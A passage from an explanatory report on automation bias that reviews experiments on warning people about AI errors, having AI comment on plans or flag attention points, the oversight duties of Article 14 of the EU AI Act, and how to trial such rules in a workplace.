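The warned groups repeated the AI's mistake less often in all three experiments. The evidence from any one of them is modest. In Experiment 3, for example, the difference between warned and unwarned people could be due to chance both before and after the AI was switched off. But if we average the three experiments, warned people made about 12 percentage points fewer of these errors once they were alone, with a plausible range of roughly 6 to 17. (For Experiment 1, this compares the "20% wrong" group with the group that had no information.)

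The warning in Experiment 3 did little while the AI was on. Warned people still made eight times as many of these errors as people who worked without AI.

Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy rate. That advice is plausible and takes no extra effort, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance.

The experiments also cannot show whether warnings make people reject good advice. Warned students did no worse on the samples that the AI got right, but people can classify almost all of these samples correctly on their own, so even someone who ignored the AI would have scored nearly perfectly on them. On a harder task, where people need the AI's help, a warning might lead them to reject good advice, as the poster did with the claims handlers. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which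 a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

The gain did not clearly extend to new cases either. After the AI was turned off, people also classified new, evenly mixed samples. In Experiment 1, the "20% wrong" group classified 45% of these in the direction of the AI's mistake, compared with 54% in the group given no information. In Experiment 2, the figures were 59% with a warning and 66% without. Both differences could be due to chance.

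None of these warnings told people which samples the AI got wrong. A claims office that has reviewed its AI's mistakes could be more specific, for example by telling staff that the AI often overlooks letters that rule out a payment. This should make it easier for staff to reject wrong advice without also rejecting correct advice, though they might then look less hard for other errors. A trial should therefore include both errors that the warning describes and errors that it doesn't.

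### Having the AI comment on a person's reasoning

Instead of proposing an answer, an assistant can give hints, as some people asked it to do in the fractions experiments, or comment on a plan that the person has already written. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared commenting on the person's plan with giving ordinary recommendations. Its 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, chose among 31 investment funds for a cautious 40-year-old.

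Everyone used two assistants based on GPT-4o, in random order. When people pressed a button, RecommendAI listed funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI first required people to write down their intended trades and reasons. It then returned their text with comments inserted in bold, pointing out overlooked risks or funds that overlapped. It was instructed not to recommend particular funds.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
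|---|---|---|
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds people looked at | 13 | 20 |
| Trades that reflected the AI's influence | 45% matched its recommendations | 23% were not in the person's plan |
| Felt confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Said that it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Preferred it overall | 11 people | 10 people |

ExtendAI took twice as long as RecommendAI, and people spent about half of that time writing. The researchers report slightly better results with ExtendAI because people spread their money over more countries (an average increase of 3.0, compared with 2.3). But the increases varied so much from person to person that a sample of 21 people is too small to establish a difference. People also spread their money across industries slightly better with RecommendAI. The researchers ran no significance tests and describe the study as exploratory.

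The interviews showed a drawback to deciding first. People who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to hold on to it, and one admitted to "looking for sentences confirming my strategy". The rule may have kept them from fixating on the AI's idea by making them fixate on their own. People who were still making up their minds said they got more from the comments. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) suggest that the best time for help is when someone has a rough idea and is still weighing it. An office could ask for two options and a sentence on each, instead of a finished decision.

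The study didn't include advice known to be wrong, so it can't show whether people accept fewer errors from an assistant that comments than from one that recommends. Researchers could test this by planting a false comment, such as a claim that two very similar funds have nothing in common, and an equally wrong recommendation. They should also measure how much good advice people reject in each case.

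### Showing where to look instead of what to do

An assistant can also point to the part of a problem that needs attention and leave the decision to the person. Zhang and Reicherts describe an experiment in which airline pilots had to choose an airport for an unplanned landing. Some saw the airport the AI recommended, while others saw a table of information on nearby airports with possible problems highlighted. The table led to less over-reliance, and decisions took no longer. Pilots who had both decided faster.

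Poulidis, Ge and colleagues distinguish attention signals, which hint at where to look, from action signals, which recommend a decision. In a study separate from the one with chess students, they tested both types on about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, the AI showed players the best move at critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

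Both signals led to better play than no help. Action signals improved the immediate move most, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but also improved the moves that followed. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of an action signal from an attention signal, while novices got less, presumably because a warning that something important is happening is little help to someone who can't work out what it is. An organisation might therefore give experienced staff attention signals and new staff more explicit help, though new staff also have the most to learn from working things out.

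Poulidis and colleagues believe that action signals reduced players' effort and left them unprepared for the next moves. But players might instead have struggled because the AI led them into positions that were too difficult for them, however hard they thought. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that a strong program's best move relies on equally strong moves afterwards, which a human player may not find.

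Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the position after the AI's move to other players of the same strength, with time to study it. If these players struggle just as much, the position is too hard for players at that level. If they do better, the original players had probably stopped thinking ahead. Outside chess, the first explanation would mean giving people advice they can carry through, and the second would mean giving them less advice.

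Attention signals may lead people to stop examining whatever the AI doesn't flag. This is one possible explanation for the fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study. The chess AI was extremely accurate, so the chess study provides little evidence about the effects of wrong or missing signals. A test of this rule should include important cases that the AI fails to flag and harmless ones that it flags.

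### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' strengths and limits, interpret their output correctly, and override or reverse it. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system.

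These duties fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name. Organisations that use the systems may also have to carry out some of the measures. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. A stock planner who asks a chatbot how much to order would normally fall outside the rule.

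As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, timeline updated October 2026). *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the oversight duties for the uses due in 2027 are unchanged.

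Vicente and Matute object that the law does not define adequate oversight or the skills overseers need. Their results show that being aware of an AI's errors is not enough. In Experiment 1, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate, yet they followed its mistakes most often. In Experiment 3, about 85% of the warned group said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, but they still made many more errors than people without AI.

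To show that its oversight works, an organisation therefore needs to know how often its staff catch errors and how much good advice they reject. Awareness of automation bias, signed statements that staff have read a warning, and training certificates are not evidence that the bias has gone.

### Trying out a rule at work

The best way to test a rule is to introduce it for a randomly chosen half of the staff. If colleagues discuss cases, assigning whole teams is safer. Both halves should judge the same settled cases, including some with errors planted in the AI's advice and some where the AI is right but people working alone often go wrong. The evaluator then compares the two halves' final accuracy, the time they took, and how often they accepted right and wrong advice.

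The trial should last for weeks. Zhang and Reicherts report that over-reliance in one of their studies grew with repeated use, even when people had only short sessions spread over a longer period. A new rule may also work at first because it is new, and then become a formality. For instance, staff who must enter their own answer before seeing the AI's may learn to type anything.

Near the end, the evaluator should add cases with a sign of error that staff have not met before. If handlers practised on letters that rule out a payment, the new cases could contain dates that don't match. The evaluator should then lift the rule and test both halves again. If the rule works only while it is in force, it may still be worth keeping, but it hasn't made anyone's thinking more flexible.

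A trial just large enough to show that a rule helps staff reject wrong advice can easily miss a fall in their acceptance of right advice that cancels the gain. Suppose that a rule raises the share of right answers that people keep against wrong advice from 25% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise, the evaluator needs about 150 cases in each half of the staff where wrong advice contradicts a right answer. In the claims office, right advice contradicts a handler twice as often as wrong advice does, so a fall in acceptance of right advice from 85% to 77.5% would cancel the whole gain. The same chance of detecting that fall requires about 420 cases in each half where right advice contradicts the handler. Both numbers are higher if people differ a lot from one another.
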